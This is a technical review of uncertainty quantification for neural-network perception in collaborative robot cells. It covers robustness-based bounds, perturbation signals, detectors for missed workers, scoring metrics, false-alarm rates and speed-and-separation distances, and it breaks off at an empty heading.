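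Baek and Kröger (2023), in *Safety Evaluation of Robot Systems via Uncertainty Quantification*, propose calculating the propagated uncertainty while the robot works. In a thesis, Baek tested the calculation in a simulation, where the true uncertainty is known. A simulated arm moved between two points while a camera tracked its end, with 6,000 frames at each of three speeds and 100,000 Monte Carlo trials. The calculated uncertainty differed from the true uncertainty by 6.3% at the lowest speed, 9.6% at the middle speed and 8.7% at the highest.

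That is accurate enough for many purposes, since engineers usually know the inputs only roughly. For safety, however, it matters whether the calculated uncertainty is too high or too low, and Baek's table gives only the size of the discrepancy. If the 83 mm calculated in the stereo example were 9% too low, the true uncertainty would be 91 mm. The simulation also tested how known errors propagate through simple geometry, and it did not include a neural network with an unknown error.

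### The sensor's error as δ, the network's sensitivity as k

Baek, Ledermann and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Measurement Uncertainties with the Probabilistic Robustness for Safety Evaluation*, link the camera's error more closely to the network, and Baek develops the idea in her thesis. It reuses the inequality from Mangal and colleagues' definition of probabilistic robustness:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ for inputs with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

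Baek sets δ, the largest distance between the recorded image and the true one, from the sensor's error, whereas research on robustness often chooses δ freely. She interprets k as the network's sensitivity to that error, so the product kδ is an upper limit on how far the error should move the output. The GUM formula likewise multiplies an uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient.

Suppose the true input x is known, for example a perfect image from a simulation, and x′ is the same scene as the camera records it. The distance between them is then the camera's error. If k is 5 mm per grey level and the wrist may move by at most 10 mm, δ can be at most 2 grey levels. A camera with an error of 3 grey levels would be too noisy for this network. Baek suggests using this limit to decide whether to improve the components that supply the images.

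A working robot has no perfect image to use as x, so x has to be another recording with its own error. If the camera makes both images 5 grey levels too bright, the offset cancels out of the distance between them. If the images have independent errors of 2 grey levels each, the distance is typically 2.8. The distance differs from the camera's error in both cases. Baek therefore gives k a larger role, and recommends recording data beforehand under constant conditions to see how the share of frames that satisfy the inequality changes with the distance between the images.

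She also distinguishes symmetric from non-symmetric uncertainty. A network may tolerate an image that is 10 grey levels too dark but fail on one that is 10 levels too bright, although both are equally far from x. Testing every direction is impossible, so she sensibly recommends testing those most likely to occur in practice. Her explanation of the difference is not quite right, because she concludes from unequal output changes that the input uncertainty is non-symmetric. The camera's errors could be symmetric and the network more sensitive to brightening than to darkening.

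### The experiment with digits and traffic signs

Baek tested the method with the moving camera described earlier, an Intel RealSense D435 on an industrial robot arm. A network classified digits from MNIST and German traffic signs from GTSRB. The arm was meant to stop when too many frames violated the inequality.

She first looked for usable values of δ and k, with 40 images per calibration experiment and three arm speeds:

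1. She took the reference images x from the dataset, as stand-ins for the true input.
2. She increased k and recorded the share of violations, with δ at 0.1 and 0.2.
3. She replaced the reference images with still recordings from the same camera and measured the violations again.
4. She compared the curves from the two kinds of reference image.

With reference images from the dataset, the share of violations necessarily fell as k rose, because a larger k permits larger output changes. When Baek widened δ to 0.2, the curve for the digits had a flat stretch where raising k made no difference. The curve for the traffic signs had no such stretch, and the signs needed a smaller k. The arm's speed also affected them less. Baek suspects that GTSRB already contains disturbed images, because a car has to recognise signs while moving.

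The flat stretches became much wider with the still recordings. Baek attributes this to both images now coming from the same camera, which puts them closer together. The right-hand side of the inequality shrinks with the distance, so satisfying it takes a larger k. She attributes the difference between the two sets of curves mainly to the camera, and concludes that the camera's error matters for k from 4.2 to 10.3. For the final test she chose δ = 0.2 and k = 11.8, just above that range, so that a violation would indicate some other disturbance.

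This calibration does not show which k best separates correct from incorrect classifications. Baek treats the rate of violations as the rate of incorrect classifications, but a large enough k removes every violation while the network keeps making the same mistakes. Choosing k for a working cell would require labelled frames and a comparison of the number of mistakes and false alarms at each value of k.

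The chosen k may also be too large for part of the range. If the network's outputs are probabilities, the Euclidean distance between two outputs cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41). With k = 11.8, the inequality permits a change that large once the input is 0.12 from the reference, so no output could violate it between 0.12 and the limit of 0.2.

Baek's pseudocode checks the inequality only for frames within δ of the reference, and stops the robot if the check fails. It contains no instruction for frames further away. These frames differ most from the reference, for instance because something covers most of the picture, so a controller should treat them as failures and slow or stop the arm.

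In the final test, the arm classified five pictures during each horizontal movement. Baek covered parts of some pictures at random and varied the lighting, then measured what share of the incorrect classifications the system detected.

| Pictures | Detected with the combined uncertainty | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Partly covered | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The method made no difference for uncovered pictures, but it raised the detection rate for partly covered ones by 33 percentage points. This is encouraging, since covered objects are a common problem in a work cell. However, the percentages could come from very few mistakes, such as five of six mistakes detected against three of six. If there were only six, detecting five would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to more than 99%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

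The table also lacks a false alarm rate, which matters because a system that stopped the arm at every frame would detect 100% of the mistakes but be useless. Baek warns that small changes in the surroundings can cause unnecessary stops, and recommends the method mainly for repetitive tasks under nearly constant conditions. She thinks the method needs more detailed information about the uncertainties before it is used in safety-critical systems, particularly because δ limits the size of a disturbance but not its direction.

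Baek says in her thesis that she will demonstrate the combined method on both image classification and 3D human joint detection, but her experiment with people did not test it. In that experiment, she estimated the network's uncertainty from changes in limb length and propagated it to the distance between person and robot, without using δ or k. The experimental support for the combined method therefore comes from image classification, and applying the method to joint positions in the example cell is an extrapolation.

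### How far the analogy holds

Baek argues that robustness and measurement uncertainty both describe how far an output deviates when its input deviates. One of her figures shows the ball of inputs within δ next to the Gaussian curve of a measuring instrument. The comparison is fair for a single measured number, because about 95% of Gaussian readings fall within two standard deviations of the mean.

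Suppose each pixel in a 307,200-pixel image has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level, and distance means the root-mean-square change per pixel. The noise averages out over so many pixels that nearly every noisy frame lies between 0.99 and 1.01 grey levels from the clean one. Increasing δ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore takes the ball from containing almost none of these frames to containing almost all of them. This means an engineer cannot usefully choose a 95% or 99% ball, whereas they could choose such an interval for a laser scanner.

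The ball also doesn't account for correlations between pixels. As with randomly perturbed copies, the effects of independent noise mostly cancel, while those of a change shared by many pixels add up. Suppose noise of 1 grey level moves the estimated wrist position by 0.1 mm, and a lamp that brightens the whole image by 1 grey level moves it by 10 mm. Both images are equally far from the original, so a k that covers the lamp has to be at least 10 mm per grey level, which overstates the effect of the noise by a factor of at least 100.

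In principle, the GUM formula could handle correlated pixel errors with a covariance for each pair of pixels, but one image has about 47 billion pairs. For correlated inputs, JCGM advises making the common cause an input of its own. The engineer can measure the network's sensitivity to brightness, blur and pixel noise separately, then multiply each sensitivity by how much that disturbance varies in the cell. If the results are 10 mm, 4 mm and 0.1 mm, and the three causes are independent, the combined uncertainty is 10.8 mm. This method keeps Baek's central idea but uses a separate δ and k for each kind of disturbance.

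*pytorch_gum_uncertainty_propagation* is a parallel attempt to bring the two fields together. Ludwig (2023), who works at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, wrote the code for a master's thesis on checking the robustness of neural networks in line with the GUM. The advantage of treating the network as part of the function f is that the sensitivities are specific to the current frame and to each direction of change, whereas a single k covers every direction.

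Baek limits her method to networks that linear functions can bound from above and below, as CROWN does. Many common networks meet this condition, but a complete pose system may also include steps whose output can jump. For example, many systems calculate a map of scores for each joint and choose the point with the highest score. If the left and right wrists have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the image can move the chosen point from one to the other. No finite k limits such a jump, so it has to count towards ε, the permitted share of exceptions.

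Baek also treats both quantities as deviations from the true result, although a stable output can still be wrong. Suppose recordings with known positions show that each mark in the stereo example is typically off by another 2 pixels, however stable it is. If these errors are independent between the two views, they raise the depth uncertainty from 83 mm to 178 mm. The engineer has to add this error separately because no δ or k includes it.

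### Counting camera noise only once

The stereo example treats the camera's 0.5-pixel error as independent of the movement in the network's output, but that movement may already include much of a camera's error. Pixel noise affects the estimated wrist position only through the network. If the perturbed copies contain realistic noise, the spread of the network's outputs already includes its effect. Recordings of a marker on the bench contain the same noise, because the software has to find the marker in noisy images, so combining the two spreads counts the noise twice.

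In the example, counting the noise twice would have a small effect. If the camera's 0.5-pixel error were entirely noise, the correct depth uncertainty would be 79 mm instead of 83 mm. With a noisier camera whose disparity scattered by 1.4 pixels, the same mistake would raise the result from 79 mm to 111 mm, and the arm would slow down more often than necessary.

Leaving out the camera's error would be worse, because some of it never passes through the network. For example, the triangulation uses the distance between the lenses. If that distance is wrong, it is equally wrong for every perturbed copy, so their spread does not reflect the error. The engineer therefore has to separate the camera errors that pass through the network from those that do not before combining anything.

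| Source of error | Where it acts | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, blur, exposure | In the image, before the network | Perturb the copies |
| Focal length, distance between the lenses | In the triangulation | Add as a separate uncertainty |
| Lenses that record at different times | In the disparity of moving objects | Add as a separate uncertainty |
| Camera position relative to the arm | In the conversion to room coordinates | Add as a separate uncertainty |
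| The camera's own matching of the two images | Nowhere, if the network marks the wrist in both | Leave out |

The engineer can easily overlook the last row and add a matching error from the camera's data sheet. The total then includes an error that does not occur in this cell.

Some causes appear in more than one row. As the camera warms up, its noise may increase and its lenses may shift, so the two effects are correlated even though one passes through the network and the other does not. Treating temperature as a separate input and measuring how each effect depends on it avoids guessing the correlation.

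### When several views agree

Agreement between several outputs can make a position look more certain than it is. Suppose 30 perturbed copies of one frame all place the wrist within a pixel of the same point. Averaging the 30 positions and dividing the uncertainty by √30 would reduce it from 1 pixel to 0.18. That reduction could be too large, because the copies share any problem in the original frame. A shadow across the wrist, for instance, would cause much the same error in all of them.

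Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* for robots that decide whether to hand an object to a person. Such a robot may put several questions about the same camera image to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about pictures. Four matching answers are weaker support for going ahead than they appear, because they all rest on one image. Identical answers could also come from separate images, and the system cannot distinguish the two cases from the answers alone, so it needs a record of which image each answer came from.

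The proposed rule takes the smallest support value in each group of related outputs and adds these values together. If four questions about one image give a handover support of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the image contributes 0.7 rather than the sum, 3.3. In a test on recorded data, Jin and colleagues duplicated every answer up to eight times, and none of the system's 720 decisions changed. The rule guarantees this result for exact copies, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

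More surprisingly, in four of 12 tests with replicated inputs on a handwriting dataset, counting the copies as separate evidence improved two standard scores for predicted probabilities but made the system worse at ranking its answers by reliability. An engineer who looked only at the probability scores could therefore choose the wrong way of counting. The ranking probably matters more for a robot, since its controller has to decide in which frames to slow down.

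A second stereo camera adds information, but its errors may be correlated with those of the first. If each camera measures a coordinate of the wrist with an uncertainty of 83 mm and the errors are independent, their average has an uncertainty of 59 mm. With a correlation of 0.5 the uncertainty is 72 mm, and with a correlation of 1 it stays at 83 mm. Jin and colleagues stress that separate groups in their method do not prove statistical independence. If both cameras feed the same network, anything it learned wrongly in training can affect both measurements.

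The engineer can estimate the correlation between the two cameras' errors by having both cameras measure known positions at the same moments. With 100 independent pairs of errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 if the correlation is near zero. If no such recordings exist, the engineer can use covariance intersection, a cautious method for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. When both cameras measure the same coordinate with an uncertainty of 83 mm, the combined uncertainty is still 83 mm.

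If the correlation between two cameras' errors is measured on ordinary frames, it may be far too low for frames where the network makes a serious mistake. The cameras can have nearly independent errors of a few pixels on most frames and still both mistake the same jacket for the worker. They then place the wrist in nearly the same position, and their agreement makes the false position look more reliable. A different kind of sensor, such as the laser scanner, would probably help more than a third camera with the same network, because it measures distances directly and does not depend on what the network has learned about clothing.

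## Testing whether the signal predicts the network's mistakes

A stable output can be wrong, as with the jacket mistaken for a worker, but missing a real worker is more dangerous. Suppose a worker crouches behind the robot arm to pick up a screw, so the camera sees only a shoulder and part of a sleeve. If the network misses the worker in the original frame, it will probably also miss them in all 30 copies, because slightly more noise or less light doesn't uncover the hidden parts. Treating a lost joint as a violation doesn't help, because the network found no joints in the original frame. If the program reports this as zero movement, it gives a dangerous frame a perfect score.

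Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, deliberately produced a similar failure. They trained an image classifier on ten classes but kept only 2% of the training images of birds and cats. The share of birds and cats it recognised fell from 77% to 9%, yet its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of mild perturbations, compared with 87% before. A network in a robot cell could fail the same way on a worker in a rain cape if its training images included few people dressed like that.

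An unstable output can also be correct. When a hand hovers over the rim of the tray, the label may flip between "hand in the tray" and "tray clear" from copy to copy, even though the label for the original frame is correct. In another of Kalita and Singh's tests, JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the labels from a group of classifiers, but only about 14% of the labels were wrong before compression. So at least about 8% were correct and changed anyway. In the cell, such frames would slow the arm unnecessarily.

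### Catching a worker the network has missed

One reply to the objection is to search the image for something other than a whole person. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, compared two checks. The first runs a second person detector and warns if it finds somebody the first one missed. The other looks for body parts and warns if it finds one, such as a hand, that belongs to no detected person. They tried three detector designs on 11,691 everyday photographs, and the main detector missed at least one person in roughly 30% of them.

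| Check | Warnings when a person was missed | Warnings when nobody was missed |
|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 3–20% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Separate body-part detector | 40–44% | 2.7–6.3% |
| One detector trained on people and body parts | 45–52% | 3.2–6.2% |

The second person detector was poor at predicting mistakes, probably because two networks that learn the same task from the same images tend to miss the same people. Detecting body parts worked clearly better, but even the best version failed to flag nearly half of the images with a missed person.

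Another approach trains a separate network on the detector's past failures. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub did this for traffic signs in *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), using the detector's internal values as input. When the network was set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct. Signs come in a few standard shapes, so missed detections of workers in odd postures are likely to be harder to catch.

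The system can also compare views or successive frames. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes a method that transfers each detection from one stereo image to the other and treats a missing match as a possible missed detection. But the two lenses in the example cell have almost the same view, so a gripper that hides the worker from one usually hides them from the other.

Comparing frames over time works if the network misses the worker only briefly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracker forgets an object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of nine in a row would be one in a billion. But *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that misses are correlated over time, because they depend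 mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A worker who crouches behind the robot's arm for half a second can easily cause 12 misses in a row.

Checks over time also cannot detect a constant offset. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) added a constant offset to pedestrians' positions. Checks on each pedestrian's history did not detect it, but comparison with the sensor data reliably detected large enough offsets. This is another reason to keep a laser scanner in the cell.

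### Recording the test frames

To find out how often the signal fails in a particular cell, the engineer has to compare it with the true error on recorded frames. A motion-capture system can supply the true joint positions, or people can mark the joints by hand. The recordings should include low sun, thick gloves, two workers at once, the arm blocking the view, and an empty bench with a jacket on a hook. They should also include workers the network has never seen. Pace, De Nunzio and colleagues (2026) split their recordings by person for this reason in *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics*.

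Before looking at the results, the engineer should decide what counts as a wrong frame. Pace and colleagues used a mean error of more than 50 mm. Judging each joint separately would make more sense for the example cell, since a mean that includes 12 accurate joints can hide a wrist that is half a metre off. Errors that make the worker seem too far from the robot arm should be counted separately, and a frame where the network misses the worker should always count as wrong.

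The network makes few mistakes on ordinary recordings. If it gets one frame in 10,000 wrong, collecting 100 wrong frames takes about a million frames, or 11 hours at 25 frames a second. Many of the wrong frames may come from the same event, because two seconds of glare can produce 50 nearly identical mistakes. Counting events is therefore safer than counting frames. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of such events, a test needs 29 independent events, and the monitor must catch them all.

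Staging the bad conditions produces mistakes much faster but makes them more common than in daily use. If the network is wrong on 10% of staged frames but only 0.01% of frames in daily use, a far larger share of the alarms will be correct in the staged recordings. The engineer can use the staged recordings to measure how many mistakes the monitor catches, and recordings of normal shifts to measure how often it raises false alarms.

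### Scoring the signal

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong frame has a higher signal than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong frames have signals of 40, 12 and 3 mm, and four right frames have signals of 2, 4, 5 and 10 mm. The wrong frame has the higher signal in nine of the 12 possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. A random signal scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

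The AUROC depends only on the order of the signal values, so doubling them all would not change it. But the controller uses the uncertainty in millimetres, so its size must also be right, which is called calibration. If the system reports a standard uncertainty of 20 mm for a coordinate and the errors are normally distributed, about 68% of them should be within 20 mm. For a classifier, 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct.

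Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, used several measures of this kind for a robot that recognises household objects. The expected calibration error groups outputs by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct label and 0.81 for a wrong one. Both scores average over all frames, so an engineer should also calculate them separately for frames in which the arm hides part of the worker.

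The most practical measure is probably the error rate that remains after rejecting the frames with the highest signals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames are wrong, and the arm rejects the 500 frames with the highest signals and slows down for them. A useless signal would catch about five of the wrong frames, leaving the error rate at 1%. If a good signal catches 80, only 20 wrong frames remain among the other 9,500, an error rate of about 0.2%.

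Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, plot accuracy against the share of rejected cases and use the area under this curve as a single score. They note that the best signal can depend on how many cases are rejected. An arm that slows down in half of all frames is of little use in a factory, so only the first few per cent of the curve matter here. A signal that does best in that range may well be the better choice, even if its total area is smaller.

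Pace and colleagues show that the same signal can score well on some measures and poorly on others. Their network converts 20 body joints into 43 anatomical landmarks, and they ran it 50 times per sequence with some of its internal values randomly switched off. The spread of the results did well on two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.63 with the true error and an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting frames with a mean error above 50 mm. Keeping only the 10% of frames with the lowest spread cut the mean error from 25.5 to 16.8 mm, but a robot could not practically reject the other 90%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, was only 0.39.

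### What each signal responds to

Softmax confidence is low when the top labels have similar scores. Running the network on perturbed copies of the input shows whether the output depends on small details. Monte Carlo dropout, the method Pace and colleagues used, keeps the input fixed and randomly switches off parts of the network, so it reflects uncertainty about what the network has learned. An ensemble measures disagreement between several trained networks. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far the input, or the network's internal response to it, is from the training data. Thumm and colleagues use one based on gradients.

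| Signal | Extra computation | A measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Almost none | AUROC 0.876 for wrong labels |
| Six perturbed copies | 8 to 15 times as much in total | AUROC 0.819 in the same test |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 runs in Pace and colleagues' study | AUROC 0.92 for errors above 50 mm |
| Ensemble of five output layers | Less than five full networks | AUROC 0.854, compared with 0.851 for one |
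| Distance from the training data | Little | AUROC 0.889 for images of an unfamiliar kind |

All the results in the table except those for Monte Carlo dropout come from Kalita and Singh, but only the first two rows are directly comparable. The ensemble members shared most of their network, so fully separate networks might do better. Softmax confidence detected the unfamiliar images as well as the distance did, with an AUROC of 0.890.

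Monte Carlo dropout also does much worse on some tasks. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) found that its uncertainty estimates had correlations of only 0.30 to 0.38 with the error when a network outlined brain tumours. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cites an earlier comparison on brain tumours in which perturbing the input predicted the error better than dropout. The ranking of the signals seems to depend heavily on the task, so a result from one network is weak evidence about another.

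### Are the perturbed copies worth their cost?

Kalita and Singh made the most direct comparison, with 201 evaluations of image classifiers. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation or a 10% increase in brightness, and combined the share of unchanged labels with the change in confidence into a score. On undisturbed images, this score was worse on average than plain softmax confidence in every family of networks. Engineers would most want a second signal for confident mistakes, but among labels with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of unchanged labels alone had an AUROC of 0.508, which is practically no better than guessing.

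The explanation is a version of the margin rule that compares the top label's lead directly with the change in the scores, without a Lipschitz constant. Kalita and Singh proved that

lead ≤ √2 × ‖change in the scores‖

whenever the label flips. They then compared images with similar leads and found that perturbations changed the scores of right and wrong ones by nearly the same amount, with an AUROC of 0.515. Whether a label flips therefore depends mostly on its lead, which the network supplies without any extra runs.

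The copies did help on noisy images, where the perturbation score beat the lead by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC because noise made the networks overconfident. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the lead. Blur removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. However, when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination of signals only to other disturbances, it gained almost nothing on noisy images. An engineer who expects noisy images in the evening should therefore include evening recordings when choosing the threshold.

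Strengthening all six perturbations in five steps reduced the signal's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755. Averaging the confidence over a different set of copies, made by mirroring and small shifts, worked better than measuring disagreement and raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. If the cell already runs such copies for a classifier, it should probably use their average confidence too.

The same inequality allows the engineer to do the perturbing in advance:

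1. Record about 1,000 frames from the cell. They need no labels.
2. Perturb each frame in several ways and multiply the largest change in its scores by √2.
3. Find the value that about 95% of the frames stay below.
4. At run time, certify a frame if its lead exceeds this value.

If new frames resemble the recorded ones, there is at most a 5% chance that a frame is certified even though one of the perturbations would flip its label. This happened for about 0.02% of frames. Certified labels were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for uncertified ones. But the method certified only 23% of images on average, and fewer than 1% of disturbed ones, so on its own it would keep the arm slow most of the time.

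Detavernier and De Bock are more optimistic about robustness. They compared it with uncertainty measures on 14 small datasets, such as medical records and credit applications. Robustness sometimes did better, and combining the two could do better than either alone. However, they perturbed the probability model instead of the input, and their classifiers were much simpler than a perception network.

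It is unclear how far Kalita and Singh's negative result applies to joint positions, because a position has no runner-up and the argument about the lead does not carry over directly. Comparisons for joints are also rare. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* identifies only one existing uncertainty method to compare against in the YOLO-Pose family, a widely used group of pose networks. Until more comparisons are available, the engineer should test the perturbed copies against the pose network's own confidence on frames from the cell, and drop the copies if they add nothing.

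Another candidate signal, which takes less computation, is how unsteadily the network's output changes over time. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on robots whose networks turn images and instructions directly into movements. It compared measures of confidence and of jerky commands with experts' ratings of 908 successful tasks, and several measures correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings. When tracking a wrist, the change in velocity is more useful than the change in position. A wrist moving steadily at 2 m/s covers 80 mm between frames even if every estimate is perfect, but its velocity hardly changes.

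### Tests in human-robot collaboration

Sajedi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Assisted Image-Processing for Human-Robot Close Collaboration*, treated the network that detects people as a sensor with its own uncertainty. They used a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, and trained a second, "surrogate" model to refine its predictions. They validated the method on data from human-robot collaboration. On EgoHands, a benchmark of hand images, it increased the mean overlap between predicted and true outlines by 4.7%. This suggests that the uncertainty was informative about the errors. But an outline can improve at the edges of hands the network had already found, so the gain is only weak evidence about missed hands.

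*Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) used an ensemble to outline an operator's hands against simple and cluttered backgrounds. For all four training datasets, clutter reduced the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and uncertainty rose, as one would hope. With the dataset that gave the best outlines, overlap fell from 0.496 to 0.479 and uncertainty rose from 0.158 to 0.195. However, that dataset also gave the highest uncertainty, so an engineer who retrains a network has to choose the alarm threshold again.

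Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues (*Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, 2023) tested how a robot should react after touching a person. A parallel robot moves a platform with several legs, and a hand can get trapped between the legs. The robot should back away after a collision but open its legs if it has clamped someone, and the wrong reaction can make it press harder on the person. A small network distinguished the two kinds of contact from estimated contact forces. If its softmax confidence was below a threshold, the robot instead switched to a "zero-g" mode, which the team regards as safe for either kind.

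The dataset had 80,000 samples from three arrangements of the robot's joints, and the team tested the network on arrangements that it had not seen in training. Raising the threshold from 50%, which never triggers the fallback, to 99% had these effects:

| True contact | Mistakes with a dangerous reaction, before | After | Correct cases sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 15% | 3% | 28% |
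| Collision | 78% | 21% | 16% |

The first two percentage columns cover only the misclassified contacts. The results are a clear success for a signal that needs almost no extra computation, and the fallback makes false alarms fairly harmless. But 32% of the misclassified collisions had a confidence above 99%, including those that still led to a dangerous reaction. A higher threshold would catch some of them but send more correctly classified contacts to the fallback.

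Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how sensor noise affects predictions of human movement. They simulated an arm reaching for three small target regions, with 1,000 trajectories for each of nine movements. They trained one set of networks on clean data and another on a mixture of data with 0%, 10% and 30% noise, then tested each set on the same kind of data it was trained on. The networks used the last 100 time steps to predict the next 50. The typical error in a joint angle was 0.01 to 0.04 radians on clean data and 0.20 to 0.31 radians on the mixture. For a 25 cm forearm, an error of 0.25 radians at the elbow shifts the predicted wrist position by about 6 cm.

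Noise also reduced the accuracy of the networks that predicted which target the person was reaching for. For movements from the starting pose, accuracy fell from 95% to 66%, and the network recognised only 15% of the reaches to one target. Bulanti and colleagues conclude that a robot should keep larger margins when its sensors get worse. They measured the loss of accuracy but did not test whether an uncertainty signal would have revealed it.

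The share of votes behind a prediction is an obvious signal of uncertainty, but it might not predict mistakes. In a sequence of 15 reaches, the system chose each target by a majority vote over many short predictions and got one wrong. The wrong target apparently had 58% of the votes, while two correct targets had only 54%. A single mistake proves little, but a narrow majority would have been a poor warning in this sequence.

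### The number of false alarms

Even a monitor with excellent scores can raise too many alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, and the network gets one frame in 10,000 wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the wrong frames but also flags 1% of the right ones would catch about 10 mistakes an hour and raise about 1,080 false alarms.

| | Frames per hour | Flagged by the monitor |
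|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 11 | about 10 |
| Right | about 107,989 | about 1,080 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct, although the monitor's AUROC would be about 0.95. The monitor raises a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. If each false alarm slowed the arm for a second and none overlapped, the arm would be slow for 18 minutes of every hour. The monitor would still miss about one wrong frame an hour.

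A low false alarm rate can therefore still produce many false alarms. The history checks in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* had a rate below 0.5%, which could mean up to 540 false alarms an hour at this frame rate. The rate would have to be about 0.009% for false alarms to be no more common than correct ones.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 1,080 false alarms to about 11 if false alarms in consecutive frames were independent. The reduction would be smaller, because the glare that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting for a second alarm would also miss any mistake that lasts only one frame, and would delay the reaction by 33 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 67 mm.

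The engineer can measure the false alarm rate without waiting for rare mistakes. If the monitor raises no false alarm in 30,000 independent frames, the rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. Recording that many frames takes only 17 minutes at 30 frames a second, but the engineer should spread them over many shifts to keep them independent.

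## Setting the robot's speed and distance from the uncertainty

An uncertainty in millimetres is more useful to a controller than an alarm alone, because the controller can add it to the distance the robot keeps from the worker. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm moves fast while the worker is far away, slows as the worker gets closer, and stops before contact. The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which the arm can still stop in time.

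### The formula, term by term

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the arm has stopped. S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can reach past the sensor's detection limit before the sensor responds. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

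For constant approach speeds, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with

(v_r + v_h) T_r + (v_r/2 + v_h) T_s

where v_r and v_h are the speeds of robot and person towards each other, T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. The robot's speed is halved in the second part because an arm that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed.

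Suppose the worker approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 m |
| S_r | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 m |
| S_s | 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.075 m |
| C | chosen | 0.200 m |
| Z_d | twice the standard uncertainty of 83 mm | 0.167 m |
| Z_r | chosen | 0.010 m |
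| S | sum | 1.142 m |

For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C = 8(d − 14), where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A curtain that detects objects of 39 mm therefore has a C of 200 mm. In the example cell, C has to cover the hand, because the network marks the wrist, and the fingertips are nearly 20 cm further out. C has to be larger if the person is holding a screwdriver.

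The uncertainty from the perception network belongs in Z_d. The 83 mm figure combines the camera's error with the movement of the network's marks, and it applies when the arm approaches along the camera's line of sight. Even with a margin of twice that figure, the worker appears farther away than they are by more than the margin in about 2.3% of readings, or 2,000 an hour. The Monte Carlo limit, which one reading in 10,000 exceeds, was 367 mm. Using that limit would raise S to 1.34 m.

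Robot arms typically measure their own position to within about 0.1 mm, so most of the 10 mm in Z_r is there for the calibration between arm and camera. Even 10 mm may be too little. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, practical guidance from the University of York, Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated such a calibration five times and obtained a spread of 5 cm.

The controller must count each uncertainty only once, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) also specifies. If the measured distance is 1.30 m, the controller can compare it with S = 1.142 m, which includes Z_d, and let the arm continue. Subtracting Z_d from both distances gives the same result, since 1.133 m is greater than 0.975 m. If the controller subtracts Z_d from the measured distance but also leaves it in S, it compares 1.133 m with 1.142 m and slows the arm unnecessarily.

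### Checking the values against the current standards

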